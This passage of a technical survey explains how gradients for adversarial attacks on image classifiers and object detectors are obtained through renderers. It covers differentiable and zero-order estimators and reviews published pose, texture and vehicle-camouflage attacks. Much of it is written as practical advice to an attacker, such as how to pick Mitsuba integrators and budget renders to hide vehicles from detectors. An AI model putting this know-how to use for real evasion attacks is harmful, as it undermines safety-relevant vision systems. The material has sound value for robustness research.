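Suppose a path leaves the camera and hits a wall that reflects half the light. It continues to a glowing panel that emits 0.4 and reflects 0.4 of what reaches it, and ends at a lamp that emits 0.5. The total is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3. On the second pass, the program follows the path from the wall onward, keeping a running total instead of a record of the whole path. All the light has reflected off the wall, so the derivative for the wall's reflectance is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. At the panel, the program subtracts the panel's own contribution of 0.2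 from the total. The remaining 0.1 has reflected off the panel, so the derivative for the panel's reflectance is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

For textures, material settings and the brightness of lamps, this gradient is unbiased. For moving geometry, it lacks the boundary term.

### Projective sampling

Zhang and colleagues returned to sampling edges in 2023, but found a better way to choose them. They built on *Path-Space Differentiable Rendering* (2020), which constructs boundary paths from the middle. Instead of starting at the camera and looking for a silhouette, the program picks a point on an edge and a direction that grazes it, and extends the ray both ways until it links the camera to a lamp. For a triangle mesh, Zhang and colleagues reduce the boundary term to

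$$\int_{\text{edges}}\int_{S} \Delta L\;W\,\sin\phi\;v\;d\omega\,dl$$

The outer integral runs along all the edges in the scene and the inner one over all directions $\omega$. $\Delta L$ is the difference between the light from the edge's own surface and the light from whatever lies behind it. $W$ is how strongly the pixel responds to light passing the edge in direction $\omega$. $v$ is the speed at which the edge moves across the ray, and $\phi$ is the angle between the ray and the edge, so an edge seen end-on has $\sin\phi = 0$ and contributes nothing.

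The integrand is nearly zero almost everywhere. A ray can graze a car's roof in countless directions, but the shadow on the road depends only on the rays that connect the lamp to a visible part of the road. Zhang and colleagues find these rays with information from ordinary rendering. When a ray from the road towards the lamp hits the car, the car is blocking the lamp there, and the program slides the hit point across the car's surface to a nearby silhouette.

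On a triangle mesh, the program can do this by walking from triangle to triangle. At each step it moves at random to one of the two neighbouring triangles that turn furthest away from the ray's starting point, because always choosing the most turned one would send too many samples to the same few edges. It stops when it reaches a triangle that is edge-on or faces away.

The program collects many such projections and divides the space of edge positions and directions into boxes, with smaller boxes where the projections cluster. It estimates each box's contribution and draws the final boundary samples mostly from the boxes that contribute most. The projections affect only where samples are placed. Since each sample is divided by its probability, the estimate stays unbiased as long as every contributing region can be sampled.

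Compared with the 2020 path-space method, projections stored in a regular grid reduced root-mean-square error by a factor of 8.1 on average, and adaptive boxes reduced it by a further factor of 2.7. Root-mean-square error is sensitive to rare, enormous samples. In one scene, projective sampling with adaptive boxes had 190 times less root-mean-square error than a competing adaptive method, but only about eight times less average absolute error. Both measures matter to an attacker, because one enormous sample can badly misdirect an optimization step. Projective sampling works less well on thin shapes such as blades of grass, which have long outlines but little surface for ordinary rays to hit.

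### Which Mitsuba integrators include the boundary term

Mitsuba calls its rendering methods integrators, and the user chooses one by name. Version 3.5.0, released in December 2023, introduced the projective integrators and removed the reparameterized ones. An attack written for an older version may therefore need changes to run on a newer one.

| Integrator | Versions | Light in the image | Moving edges in the gradient |
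|---|---|---|---|
| `prb` | Before and after 3.5.0 | All bounces | None |
| `direct_reparam` | Before 3.5.0 | Direct light only | Outlines and shadows |
| `prb_reparam` | Before 3.5.0 | All bounces | Outlines and shadows by default |
| `direct_projective` | From 3.5.0 | Direct light only | Outlines and shadows |
| `prb_projective` | From 3.5.0 | All bounces | Outlines, shadows and reflections |

For a shape or pose attack, `prb` has the same silhouette error as plain automatic differentiation, however realistic its images are. One of the path-replay integrators in mitransient, a Mitsuba add-on that simulates light's travel time, has the same error, according to its manual. For a texture attack, `prb` is the better choice because boundary samples would be wasted.

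The right integrator can still omit the boundary term if its settings are wrong. Mitsuba's tutorial on projective sampling describes separate sample counts for the interior term, visible outlines, and indirect edges such as those of shadows. Setting a count to zero removes that part of the gradient. The tutorial bends a curve until its two shadows form a moon and a star, and it uses only the samples for indirect edges because the cameras see only the shadows. Those samples depend heavily on the projections that guide them. At 1,024 samples per pixel, the guided gradient is close to a finite-difference reference, while the unguided one is very far off. Mitsuba's documentation for the June 2026 release still includes this tutorial.

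Including the boundary term isn't enough if the interior term is wrong. Worchel and colleagues, who found the error in Mitsuba's interior term, tested its effect by trying to recover a teapot's position and orientation from a single image. Mitsuba 3.6.4's `prb_projective` often failed, and its derivatives sometimes had the wrong sign. The researchers' own integrator, which corrects the interior term but has no explicit boundary term, succeeded every time.

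Outlines still matter despite this result. The corrected integrator samples points that move with each surface, so its interior term already includes part of the effect of a moving outline. For example, a bright, fully visible slab on a black background needs no boundary term under this method. The boundary term is still needed where one surface covers or uncovers another.

Mitsuba 3 corrected the interior term in version 3.7.0, and the updated integrators also run about 30% faster. But Worchel and colleagues found a second error. When they combined their corrected interior term with Mitsuba's own projective boundary term, the result was closer to finite differences but still biased because of the boundary term. They couldn't tell whether the method or the code caused this. Mitsuba's release notes up to version 3.9.1, from August 2026, list no fix for it. An attacker who relies on `prb_projective`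 should therefore check a few derivatives against finite differences first.

redner doesn't use radiative backpropagation, so Worchel and colleagues consider it unaffected by the interior error.

### Noise under a neural-network loss

The gradient of an attack's loss can be biased even when the path tracer's gradient is unbiased for each pixel. The attack multiplies the noisy derivative of the image by the network's gradient, which is also noisy because the attacker has to compute it at a noisy image.

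Take one pixel with true value $I$ and true derivative $J = dI/d\theta$, and let $g(I) = d\mathcal{L}/dI$ be the network's gradient. The renderer returns unbiased estimates $\hat I$ and $\hat J$. Each averages $N$ samples, and a single sample of the pixel's value has variance $\sigma^2$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[g(\hat I)\,\hat J] = \mathbb{E}[g(\hat I)]\,J + \mathrm{Cov}\big(g(\hat I),\hat J\big)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[g(\hat I)] \approx g(I) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g''(I)\,\frac{\sigma^2}{N}$$

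The first line follows from the definition of covariance. The second is a Taylor expansion whose linear term disappears because the errors in $\hat I$ average to zero. The product is unbiased only if the covariance and $g''$ are both zero.

The covariance arises when the renderer uses the same samples for the image and its derivative. Suppose a surface has reflectance $\rho$, and half of the light paths from it reach the lamp. A path that reaches the lamp returns $2\rho$ and the others return 0, so the pixel's true value is $\rho$. The derivatives are 2 and 0. Let the loss be the squared difference from a target of 0.5. At $\rho = 0.5$ the pixel's true value matches the target, so the true gradient is zero. But paths that reach the lamp raise both the pixel's estimated value and its derivative, so overestimates get more weight in the gradient than underestimates. With $N$ samples per pixel,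 the average gradient is $1/N$. With four samples, the optimizer would darken the surface until $\rho = 0.4$.

With shared samples, the optimizer minimizes the average loss over noisy images, and darker surfaces render with less noise. That objective would suit an attacker who tests the object in equally noisy renders, but not one who wants to fool a network with a photograph.

The covariance is zero when the image and the derivative are estimated from independent samples. Mitsuba's rendering function accepts a separate random seed for each, so they can use different paths. Path replay reuses random numbers only between its own two passes, so it doesn't correlate the derivative with the image that the network received.

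For a squared-error loss, independent samples remove the bias completely, because $g$ is linear and $g''$ is zero. A neural network's gradient isn't linear, so some bias can remain. If $g(I) = 3I^2$ in the same example, the correct value at $\rho = 0.5$ is 0.75, but the average is 0.94 with four samples and 0.76 with 100, a relative error of $1/N$. In a full image, noise in every pixel can affect the network's gradient at every other pixel, so many small errors may add up. Many networks also have gradients that jump at certain inputs, so the formula gives only a rough estimate of the bias.

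Taking more samples per image reduces this bias, but rendering more images does not. An attacker with a fixed budget therefore has to divide it between the number of views and the number of samples per view.

Noise does further harm when an attack keeps only the sign of each gradient component, as Zeng, Liu and colleagues did. In the reparameterized example pixel, a random sample is 3.33 with probability 0.3 and −0.29 with probability 0.7. The expected value is the correct 0.8, but a single sample has the wrong sign 70% of the time, and the average of four samples has the wrong sign 24% of the time. Edge sampling avoids this problem in this pixel because every sample is zero or positive.

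A denoiser can reduce noise without more samples by smoothing the image. *Shape, Light, and Material Decomposition from Images using Monte Carlo Rendering* (2022) combines denoising with better sampling, because even large sample counts left enough noise to make optimization very difficult. But a denoiser blends neighbouring pixels, which replaces some of the variance with bias and can blur the fine patterns that many adversarial textures depend on.

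## Zero-order gradient estimates and their cost

Unlike the gradients in the previous sections, which all come from code inside the renderer, a zero-order estimate needs only finished images. These images already contain any shadows, reflections and moving outlines, so the estimate accounts for them without special treatment. But it either takes many renders or is very noisy, and often both.

### Three estimators

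Write $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ for the loss of the image rendered from the parameters $\theta$, and $d$ for the number of parameters. Central differences change one parameter at a time:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_i} \approx \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta+\epsilon_i e_i)-\mathcal{L}(\theta-\epsilon_i e_i)}{2\epsilon_i}$$

Here $\epsilon_i$ is the step size, and $e_i$ is a vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. Zeng, Liu and colleagues used this method when they attacked through Blender.

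Simultaneous perturbation changes every parameter at once, each one up or down at random. Deliot, Heitz and Belcour (2024), in *Transforming a Non-Differentiable Rasterizer into a Differentiable One with Stochastic Gradient Estimation*, write it as

$$\widehat{\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_i}} = \frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta+s\odot\epsilon)-\mathcal{L}(\theta-s\odot\epsilon)}{2 s_i\epsilon_i}$$

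Each sign $s_i$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. One pair of renders gives an estimate for every parameter. To see why this works, suppose the loss is nearly linear over the step and all the steps are equal. With $G_i$ for the true derivative, the estimate for parameter $i$ is then

$$G_i + \sum_{j\neq i} s_i s_j\,G_j$$

The product $s_i s_j$ is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so the contributions of the other parameters average to zero, but they add noise to any single estimate.

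Gaussian smoothing draws the perturbation from a bell curve. It estimates the gradient of a smoothed loss, the average of $\mathcal{L}$ over random perturbations of spread $\tau$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\tau(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_w[\mathcal{L}(\theta+\tau w)], \qquad \nabla\mathcal{L}_\tau(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_w\left[\frac{\mathcal{L}(\theta+\tau w)-\mathcal{L}(\theta)}{\tau}\,w\right]$$

Each entry of $w$ is an independent normal random number with mean 0 and variance 1. Because the mean is 0, subtracting $\mathcal{L}(\theta)$ doesn't change the estimate's average, but it greatly reduces its noise. If the loss is 5, the perturbed loss is 5.02 and $\tau$ is 0.01, the estimate is $2w$ with the subtraction and $502w$ without it.

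### Renders per step

Central differences need two renders per parameter. An attacker who adjusts position, rotation and scale on three axes has nine parameters and needs 18 renders for one gradient. A colour texture of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 parameters and needs 393,216 renders. At one millisecond per render, a single step on the texture with one view takes over six and a half minutes. Averaging over 40 views, as Athalye and colleagues did, raises the counts to 720 renders for the pose and almost 16 million for the texture.

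Random signs need two renders per estimate for any number of parameters, and $N$ samples of Gaussian smoothing need $N+1$. The noise, however, grows with the number of parameters. If all the derivatives have the same size $a$, the formula above gives a random-sign estimate a standard deviation of $a\sqrt{d-1}$. The table shows what this means for a pose, for a small colour pattern of 16 by 16 pixels, and for the full texture:

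| Parameters | Renders for central differences | Noise in one random-sign estimate, relative to the derivative | Chance that one estimate has the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18 | 2.8 | 64% |
| 768 | 1,536 | 28 | about 51% |
| 196,608 | 393,216 | 443 | about 50.1% |

The attacker must average $d-1$ estimates to bring the noise down to the size of the derivative, which takes nearly as many renders as central differences. Random signs therefore don't reduce the number of renders needed for an accurate gradient, but they let the attacker start moving before having one. For small steps, following a single estimate never raises the loss. However, the average squared cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is only $1/d$, so with 196,608 parameters almost all of each step is wasted.

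Random signs suit expectation over transformation because the attacker has to average over views anyway. Deliot and colleagues draw new signs for each view, so the same average reduces the noise from both the signs and the views. Forty views of a nine-parameter pose then need 80 renders instead of 720, and the noise from the signs falls to about 0.45 times the derivative. For the full texture, that noise would still be 70 times the derivative. Both renders in a pair must share the same view, light and background, or the difference in loss will mostly reflect the change of view.

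### Choosing the step size

The earlier pixel has an edge at $p = 0.3$ between colours of 1 and 0.2, and ten evenly spaced samples. The true derivative is 0.8. With a step of 0.01, the renders at 0.29 and 0.31 are identical, so the estimate is zero, the same wrong value that automatic differentiation gives. With a step of 0.06, the edge crosses one sample in each direction, and the estimate is 0.16/0.12 ≈ 1.33. With a step of 0.1, the estimate is 0.16/0.2 = 0.8.

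A path tracer places its samples at random, so a small step makes the gradient estimate noisy. With 100 samples, the pixel's value has a standard deviation of about 0.037. The difference between two independent renders is noisier, and the estimator divides it by $2\epsilon$. The estimate's standard deviation is 2.6 at a step of 0.01, over three times the true derivative, and 0.26 at a step of 0.1.

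If both renders use the same random seed, only the samples that the edge crosses change colour, and the standard deviation falls to 0.56 at the small step and 0.16 at the large one. But at the small step, about 13% of seeds place no sample in the strip that the edge crosses, and so give an estimate of zero.

Large steps blur the loss because, for a single parameter, the central difference equals the derivative of the average loss over the interval from $\theta-\epsilon$ to $\theta+\epsilon$. If the edge in the example moves by a whole pixel in each direction, the estimate for its own pixel is 0.4. The estimates for the left and right neighbours are 0.28 and 0.12, although both true derivatives are zero. The total is still 0.8, but if a network responds differently to the three pixels, the attacker's estimate of the loss gradient would differ from the true one.

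Whether the blur is harmful depends on the attack. Suppose a network misreads a car only within one degree of a certain angle. A step of five degrees averages the successes in that narrow range with the failures around it, so the search may miss the range entirely. This is a problem for an attacker who wants a single successful image, but it helps one who needs the attack to survive small changes of angle, since a solution in that range would be too fragile.

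Deliot and colleagues choose steps that make a small but measurable change in the image. They move vertices by one or two pixels on average, and change textures by the smallest difference that the texture's number format can store, which is 1/255 of the full range in an 8-bit file. Changing a texture doesn't move any edges, so the step doesn't have to be large enough to reach an edge. If the image is linear in the texture, central differences give the image's derivative exactly at any step size, and only the curvature of the victim network limits the step.

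### Bias at discontinuities

In *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?*, Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues (2022) compare zero-order estimates with first-order ones, which average exact derivatives taken at random samples. They study physics simulators, where the outcome can jump, as when a thrown ball just clears a wall instead of hitting it. They prove that the zero-order estimate of the smoothed objective's gradient is unbiased even if the outcome jumps. The first-order estimate is guaranteed to be unbiased only if the simulation is continuous and the cost function is smooth.

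The simplest example is a step function. Its average over random perturbations rises smoothly, but the step's first-order derivative is zero at every sampled point, as in the edge pixel.

The variance of the first-order estimates doesn't reveal the error, because they are all zero. Suh and colleagues show that steep but continuous functions can be just as misleading. They describe an estimate that is $1/\beta$ with a small probability $\beta$ and zero otherwise. Its true average is 1, but a small batch will usually contain only zeros and appear to have no variance. They call this "empirical bias". Soft Rasterizer with a very narrow blur behaves similarly, so a few views can all give a gradient that is far too small.

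The unbiased estimate can be very noisy. For a single perturbed parameter list, the paper's upper bound on the variance is proportional to $d/(N\tau^2)$, so halving the spread of the perturbations or using four times as many parameters quadruples the bound. In the experiments, first-order gradients did better when two objects pushed against each other through soft springs, while zero-order gradients did better when the springs were stiff. In a tennis task with 21 parameters, a controller trained on first-order gradients still missed many balls.

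Suh and colleagues also combine the two estimates:

$$\hat g = \alpha\,\hat g_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\hat g_0$$

where $\hat g_1$ is the first-order estimate and $\hat g_0$ the zero-order one. If both are unbiased and independent, the best weight is $\alpha = V_0/(V_0+V_1)$, where $V_0$ and $V_1$ are their variances. At a discontinuity this rule fails badly. In the edge pixel, $V_1$ is zero, so the rule puts all the weight on the wrong gradient. Suh and colleagues therefore reduce $\alpha$ when the two estimates differ too much.

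Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?*, repeated these experiments. They confirmed that the first-order estimate and the plain variance-weighted mixture stall at explicit discontinuities. But they had to set the threshold for the 2022 safeguard separately for each task, with values from 0.005 to 100 million. Their replacement uses only the zero-order estimate when the loss values vary a lot but the gradients hardly vary, and one setting worked for all the tasks.

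Onoda and colleagues also question how often bias is the main problem. They had expected bias in the stiff pushing task, but concluded that the problem was variance. They also tested three standard robot-control tasks, making contact 10 times stiffer than usual in one and 50 times stiffer in another. Plain variance weighting did well without any check for discontinuities, and a version that set the weights separately at each time step did better in the two stiffened tasks. The mathematical result of 2022 still holds, but variance caused more problems than bias in these benchmarks.

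### From simulators to renderers

Both papers test physics simulators, so their results apply only partly to rendering. A simulated robot may go many time steps without a collision, but almost every image of an object contains outlines. For a shape or pose attack through a renderer with no boundary term, the 2022 results on explicit discontinuities are probably the better guide.

The proof of bias does not apply to a renderer that estimates the boundary term, because the first-order estimator in that proof is plain automatic differentiation. Redner and Mitsuba's projective integrators add samples at the edges, so an attacker who uses them mainly faces noise, as in the 2026 benchmarks, and any implementation errors. Finite differences can still be competitive when there are few parameters. In the search for a knot-shaped object's position, they succeeded from more starting points than reparameterized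 gradients did, and a central-difference gradient over two parameters takes only four renders.

Texture attacks don't move edges, so these discontinuities don't arise. For these attacks, a zero-order estimate is worth computing only if the attacker can't get a gradient from the renderer.

The theory also guarantees an unbiased gradient only for the smoothed loss, whose minima can differ from those of the original loss. This matters less with expectation over transformation, which already averages over poses. Smoothing changes the objective only slightly if it perturbs the pose no more than the attacker's random views do.

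### Crediting each pixel to the parameters that touch it

Most of the noise in a random-sign estimate comes from parameters that have nothing to do with each other. Repainting a car's bonnet doesn't affect the pixels that show its door, but both changes enter the same loss difference. Deliot and colleagues remove this noise by splitting the loss into pixels. They want an image to match a target, so their loss is a sum of squared pixel errors, $f=\sum_p f_p$. They add up only the errors of pixels that parameter $i$ touches:

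$$\widehat{\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_i}} = \sum_{p\ \text{touched by}\ i} \frac{f_p(\theta+s\odot\epsilon)-f_p(\theta-s\odot\epsilon)}{2 s_i\epsilon_i}$$

To find the right parameters, the rasterizer also records which triangle each pixel shows and which point of the texture it reads. A pixel on a textured mesh contributes to the gradient estimates for nine vertex coordinates and the three colour values of one texture pixel. In theory it should contribute to the estimates for every texture pixel it covers, but Deliot and colleagues found that using only the nearest one was sufficient at high resolution. The noise at each pixel therefore comes from about a dozen parameters, regardless of how many the scene has.

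One experiment fitted loose coloured triangles to an image, with about 12,000, 120,000 and 1.2 million parameters. The version that used the whole image's error was slower and became impractical at the larger sizes, while the per-pixel version still worked with 1.2 million parameters.

Deliot and colleagues also optimized a mesh of 1,748 vertices with a 1,024-by-1,024 texture, about 3.15 million parameters. On an NVIDIA 4090 graphics card, each step took 21 milliseconds with 16 gradient estimates, compared with 33 milliseconds for nvdiffrast with eight images. nvdiffrast's gradients were less noisy, but the results looked similar after the same time. They attribute nvdiffrast's slower steps to its PyTorch environment.

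An attacker can't use their formula directly, because a classifier's loss isn't a sum of pixel errors. Whether a network reports a rifle depends on many pixels together, so no pixel has a loss of its own. The following extension is an inference from their method, and they didn't test it. Let $I^+$ and $I^-$ be the two perturbed images, and let $g_p$ be pixel $p$'s part of $d\mathcal{L}/dI$ at the unperturbed image. For small changes,

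$$\mathcal{L}(I^+)-\mathcal{L}(I^-) \approx \sum_p g_p\cdot(I_p^+-I_p^-)$$

The right-hand side is a sum over pixels, so the same crediting rule applies:

$$\widehat{\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta_i}} = \sum_{p\ \text{touched by}\ i} \frac{g_p\cdot(I_p^+-I_p^-)}{2 s_i\epsilon_i}$$

For example, if two texture pixels each affect a different image pixel with a derivative of 0.6, and the network's gradient is 2 at the first image pixel and −1 at the second, the true loss gradient is (1.2, −0.6). One render uses a texture with the first pixel raised by 0.01 and the second lowered by 0.01, and the other render reverses these changes. The image pixels differ by 0.012 and −0.012 between the two renders, so the loss differs by 0.036. The ordinary random-sign estimate is (1.8, −1.8), while the credited estimate equals the true gradient, (1.2, −0.6).

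With $N$ sign patterns per view, this takes $2N+1$ renders and one backward pass through the network, because $g$ stays the same. The attacker needs white-box access to the network, or a substitute for it, but doesn't need derivatives from the renderer. The linear approximation gets worse if the perturbation changes the image enough to change $g$. This is more likely when high-contrast outlines move by a pixel or two than when a texture changes by 1/255.

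At an object's outline, a pixel's centre can show the background until a triangle moves over it. If the program attributes the pixel's change only to the surface visible in the unperturbed image, it misses the triangle's effect. It should therefore attribute the change to the triangles visible in either perturbed image. The method gives pose attacks almost no benefit, since every pose parameter affects nearly every pixel of the object.

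Deliot and colleagues restrict their method to directly visible surfaces. If a car moves and its shadow darkens a pixel that shows only the road, the car's vertices get no gradient from that pixel. This limitation should matter less for a texture attack, because the rendered difference at a car pixel already includes the light and shadow falling on the paint. The estimate misses only the paint's effect on other surfaces, such as a coloured reflection on the road.

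### Fitting a local model of the loss

Fischer and Ritschel (2024), in *ZeroGrads*, train a small neural network to predict the loss near the current parameters and then differentiate the network. At each step, their program:

1. draws random parameter lists near the current one and adds a smaller random offset to each, which smooths the loss;
2. renders the scenes and computes their losses;
3. updates the network so that its predictions are closer to those losses;
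4. finds the network's gradient at the current parameters by automatic differentiation and moves the parameters along it.

The ZeroGrads network keeps its weights between steps, so it retains information from earlier renders, while a random-sign estimate starts afresh each time. Each step takes one render per random list, and the user chooses the number of lists. ZeroGrads needs only the value of the loss, so both the renderer and the victim network can be black boxes.

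Fischer and Ritschel tested ZeroGrads on the 196,608 values of a 256-by-256 colour texture, which they adjusted until the render matched a target. With the same number of renders for each method, ZeroGrads succeeded. Random-sign perturbation and their earlier version of Gaussian smoothing made progress but needed more time, and a genetic algorithm failed to converge. CMA-ES, which tracks how every pair of parameters varies together, ran out of memory on a machine with 64 gigabytes because its table of these pairs would have almost 39 billion entries.

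The texture test is easier than an attack because each texture pixel affects the error separately, whereas a classifier's loss couples the pixels. The test closest to an attack in this respect had 35,152 coupled parameters, the weights of a small network that draws handwritten digits. ZeroGrads converged on that test, but Gaussian smoothing did not. On a mesh with 2,562 vertices, where outlines also move, the final errors were 0.0013 for ZeroGrads and 0.0018 for Gaussian smoothing, while random signs failed. None of these tests used a loss designed to fool a network.

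Fischer and Ritschel found that the size of ZeroGrads' gradients varied much less than that of the other two estimators, but they point out that this doesn't show the gradients are correct. They add that analytic gradients have even less variance and usually perform better where they exist. Analytic gradients may not exist for the refractive index of glass, which Mitsuba's `prb` can't differentiate, but ZeroGrads recovered it using only Mitsuba's rendered images. ZeroGrads failed when it had to choose furniture and place it in a room at the same time, partly because pushing a wrong object out of the picture also reduced the error.

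### Vehicle camouflage without a differentiable renderer

Attackers had used a learned stand-in for the loss several years earlier. In *CAMOU*, Zhang, Foroosh and colleagues (2019) looked for a paint pattern that hides a vehicle from object detectors, and they tested patterns in a simulator that returned no gradients. The survey *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the procedure. A substitute network takes the pattern, the background and the vehicle as inputs and predicts the detector's score. The attacker adjusts the pattern to lower the predicted score, adds the new pattern to the training set, and retrains the network. Moving the simulator's camera provides different views.

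This network differs from ZeroGrads mainly in that it has to predict scores for whole sets of patterns and backgrounds, not just for small changes around the current pattern. Following its gradient may lower the predicted score without lowering the real one. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* identifies this as a weakness because the network never renders the vehicle, so its predictions can differ from the detector's output on a real render.

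*CAMOU* reports that the pattern hid the vehicle in many test cases and also worked on other vehicles, surroundings and detectors. Later comparisons found a weaker effect. In *FCA* (2021), which optimizes a camouflage through a differentiable renderer, four detectors still found 70% to 76% of vehicles with CAMOU patterns. In *ACTIVE* (2023), four detectors had an average precision of 59% to 68% on such vehicles. Average precision measures how reliably a detector finds objects without false alarms, so a lower value means a stronger attack.

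*Physical Adversarial Attack on Vehicle Detector in the Carla Simulator* (2020), by Wu and colleagues, uses no gradient. The attack searches for a small mosaic of colours, then enlarges it and repeats it across the vehicle. Later papers call the search a genetic algorithm, a method that varies candidate solutions and keeps the ones that work better. In *ACTIVE*, Wu and colleagues' patterns, like CAMOU's, lowered the detection scores but not by enough to cause misclassification. *Crafting Physical Adversarial Examples by Combining Differentiable and Physically Based Renders* attributes the search's weak results to the large number of possible colours.

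A small pattern makes such a search possible but limits what the search can find. One later comparison (Suryanto, 2022) used patterns of 16 by 16 pixels for both attacks because CAMOU had worked best at that size. Such a pattern has 768 colour values, 256 times fewer than the full texture. Central differences would need 1,536 renders per view, or about two and a half minutes if each render took a tenth of a second.

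*DTA* (Suryanto, Kim and colleagues, 2022) says that substitute networks and genetic searches inevitably perform worse than white-box attacks. Its own attack trains a network to imitate the rendered image instead of the detector's score. *ACTIVE* reports much better results for DTA than for either older attack. This is fairly good evidence for the value of gradients, but it isn't conclusive, because DTA also uses a small repeated pattern and accounts for the simulator's lighting, and because the rival attacks' developers reran the older methods themselves.

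*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most later camouflage attacks use differentiable renderers. But having gradients didn't guarantee a better result. *ACTIVE* found that FCA and another attack that use simple differentiable renderers performed much worse than its own method in a realistic simulator, and it attributes this to their inability to account for the simulator's physical conditions during optimization.

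## How gradient errors affect attacks on pose, shape and texture

An attacker uses a gradient only to find a change that fools the network, so an inaccurate gradient does no harm if the search still succeeds. Whether it succeeds depends largely on what the attacker changes. A pose consists of a few numbers that each affect the whole image of the object, while a mesh or texture consists of thousands or millions that each affect a small patch. Experiments suggest that inaccurate gradients hinder pose attacks much more than mesh or texture attacks, although none of the experiments completely isolates the gradient's effect.

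Many of these experiments date from 2017 to 2019 and attacked models that are now old, such as AlexNet (2012) and Inception-v3 (2015). Their success rates can't be used to predict how current models would fare, but the comparisons between methods within each experiment are still useful.

### Three ways to search for a pose

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) ran the most direct test in *Strike (with) a Pose*. They bought 3D models of 30 objects, 20 of them vehicles, and rendered them against a plain background. The attacker could move and rotate an object but not change its shape, texture or lighting.

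Making Inception-v3 misclassify an object did not require gradients. At random positions and rotations, the classifier recognized the median object only 3% of the time. Alcorn and colleagues therefore set the harder task of making it output a particular wrong class. For each object, they targeted the 50 wrong classes that random search had produced most often, and made 50 attempts at each class with every method. Each attempt started from the best of 300 random poses and ran for 100 steps.

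Random search drew a new pose at each step, at distances that had looked promising. The finite-difference attack used central differences and ModernGL, a fast ordinary rasterizer. It represented each rotation angle by its sine and cosine, which gave nine parameters and therefore required 18 renders per step. The third attack followed the analytic gradient from Neural Mesh Renderer.

| Method | Median hit rate | Median of the highest probability reached for the target class |
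|---|---|---|
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Neural Mesh Renderer's gradient | 32% | 0.22 |

For the same number of steps, finite differences needed about 1,800 renders per attempt, while random search needed about 100 if it rendered one pose per step. A 78% hit rate over 100 independent draws corresponds to about 1.5% per draw, and at that rate 1,800 draws would almost always hit the target. The advantage of finite differences over random search may therefore come from the extra renders rather than the gradient.

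The two renders in each finite-difference pair differed by only 0.001 in one parameter. For a single pixel containing an edge, a step this small would usually give an estimate of zero, but a change of pose moves the whole outline. A rotation of 0.001 radians moves a point 100 pixels from the axis by up to a tenth of a pixel. If an outline 600 pixels long moves outward by that much, it passes about 60 pixel centres. The two images therefore differ along the outline, and the estimate includes the boundary term.

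### How much of the gap comes from the gradient

Alcorn and colleagues warn that the 32% is not directly comparable with the other two figures. The attack with Neural Mesh Renderer's gradient also used that renderer's images, which differed from ModernGL's in surface detail and lighting.

Poor image quality is probably not the main cause. Neural Mesh Renderer does not subdivide surfaces to sharpen the image, so the researchers did this manually, raising the average number of triangles per object from 9,908 to 147,849. Inception-v3 then recognized 83% of ordinary views rendered by Neural Mesh Renderer, compared with 77% of real ImageNet photographs.

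Lighting is harder to rule out, because the researchers matched it by eye. In a separate test, they rendered each object at three levels of brightness and listed the 50 most common wrong classes at each level. For the median object, only 47% of the classes that appeared on any list appeared on all three. The attack's targets came from random search, apparently in ModernGL alone, so some may have been rare under Neural Mesh Renderer's lighting. The paper doesn't report a random search inside Neural Mesh Renderer, which would have shown how much harder the task was there.

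The best evidence that the gradient itself is at fault comes from a footnote about preliminary tests that used only Neural Mesh Renderer. In those tests, finite differences were more stable and effective than the renderer's own gradient. Both attacks used the same kind of image, so neither lighting nor image quality can explain the difference. The data were not published.

Neural Mesh Renderer draws no random samples, so the same pose gives essentially the same gradient every time. Its gradient has been called "noisy", but the erratic behaviour appears only when the pose changes. The slope of the renderer's artificial ramp depends on how far an edge lies from a pixel's centre, so a tiny movement can change the slope by a large factor. The error is therefore a bias that varies with pose, not variance, and rendering the same pose repeatedly would not reduce it.

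The 32% already includes one attempt to compensate for gradient errors. Alcorn and colleagues replaced the object's single rotation with a chain of 50 and used gradients to adjust them all. More rotations raised the success rate and shortened the search. But all 50 gradients came from the same image, so the chain could not average out the errors. If the rotations are small, each receives nearly the same gradient and the object turns about 50 times as far in one step, so the improvement may have come just from larger steps.

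Using six cameras lowered the success rate on both objects tested, from 44% to 23% for a bald eagle and from 15% to 4% for a cat. However, the attack used only the gradient from the camera with the lowest loss at each step, so the experiment did not test whether averaging all six gradients would have helped.

### Why many local parameters tolerate errors

A simple calculation suggests why a pose attack would be especially vulnerable. Let $g_p$ be the network's gradient at pixel $p$. Suppose a small change in the parameter $\theta$ changes that pixel by $a_p$ through the interior term and by $b_p$ through the boundary term. Then

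$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\theta} = \sum_p g_p\,a_p + \sum_p g_p\,b_p$$

For a pose parameter, the interior and boundary sums both cover the whole object. If the interior sum is 3 and the boundary sum is −10, the true derivative is −7, but a renderer without the boundary term returns 3. The attacker then moves the object in the wrong direction, and at most five other pose parameters can compensate.

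On a mesh, every vertex has its own derivative. Suppose a step lowers the loss by one unit for each vertex it moves the right way, and 100 of the mesh's 1,000 vertices lie on the outline. Even if all 100 moved the wrong way and each raised the loss by one unit, the step would still lower the loss by 900 − 100 = 800 units, or 80% of what an exact gradient would achieve.

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, measured how well attacks on image pixels tolerate gradient errors. They changed every pixel value by the same small amount, up or down according to the sign of an estimated gradient. When they set a random 20% of the signs correctly and chose the rest by coin flip, a single step still made the classifier misclassify more than 60% of the images.

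Half of the coin flips are right by chance, so about 60% of all the signs in that test were correct. If all the derivatives have the same size, the wrong 40% cancel part of the gain from the correct 60%, and the step achieves 20% of the possible reduction in loss. An Inception-v3 input has 268,203 values, so chance hardly affects this result. With only six parameters, each with a 60% chance of the right sign, the step fails to lower the loss 46% of the time.

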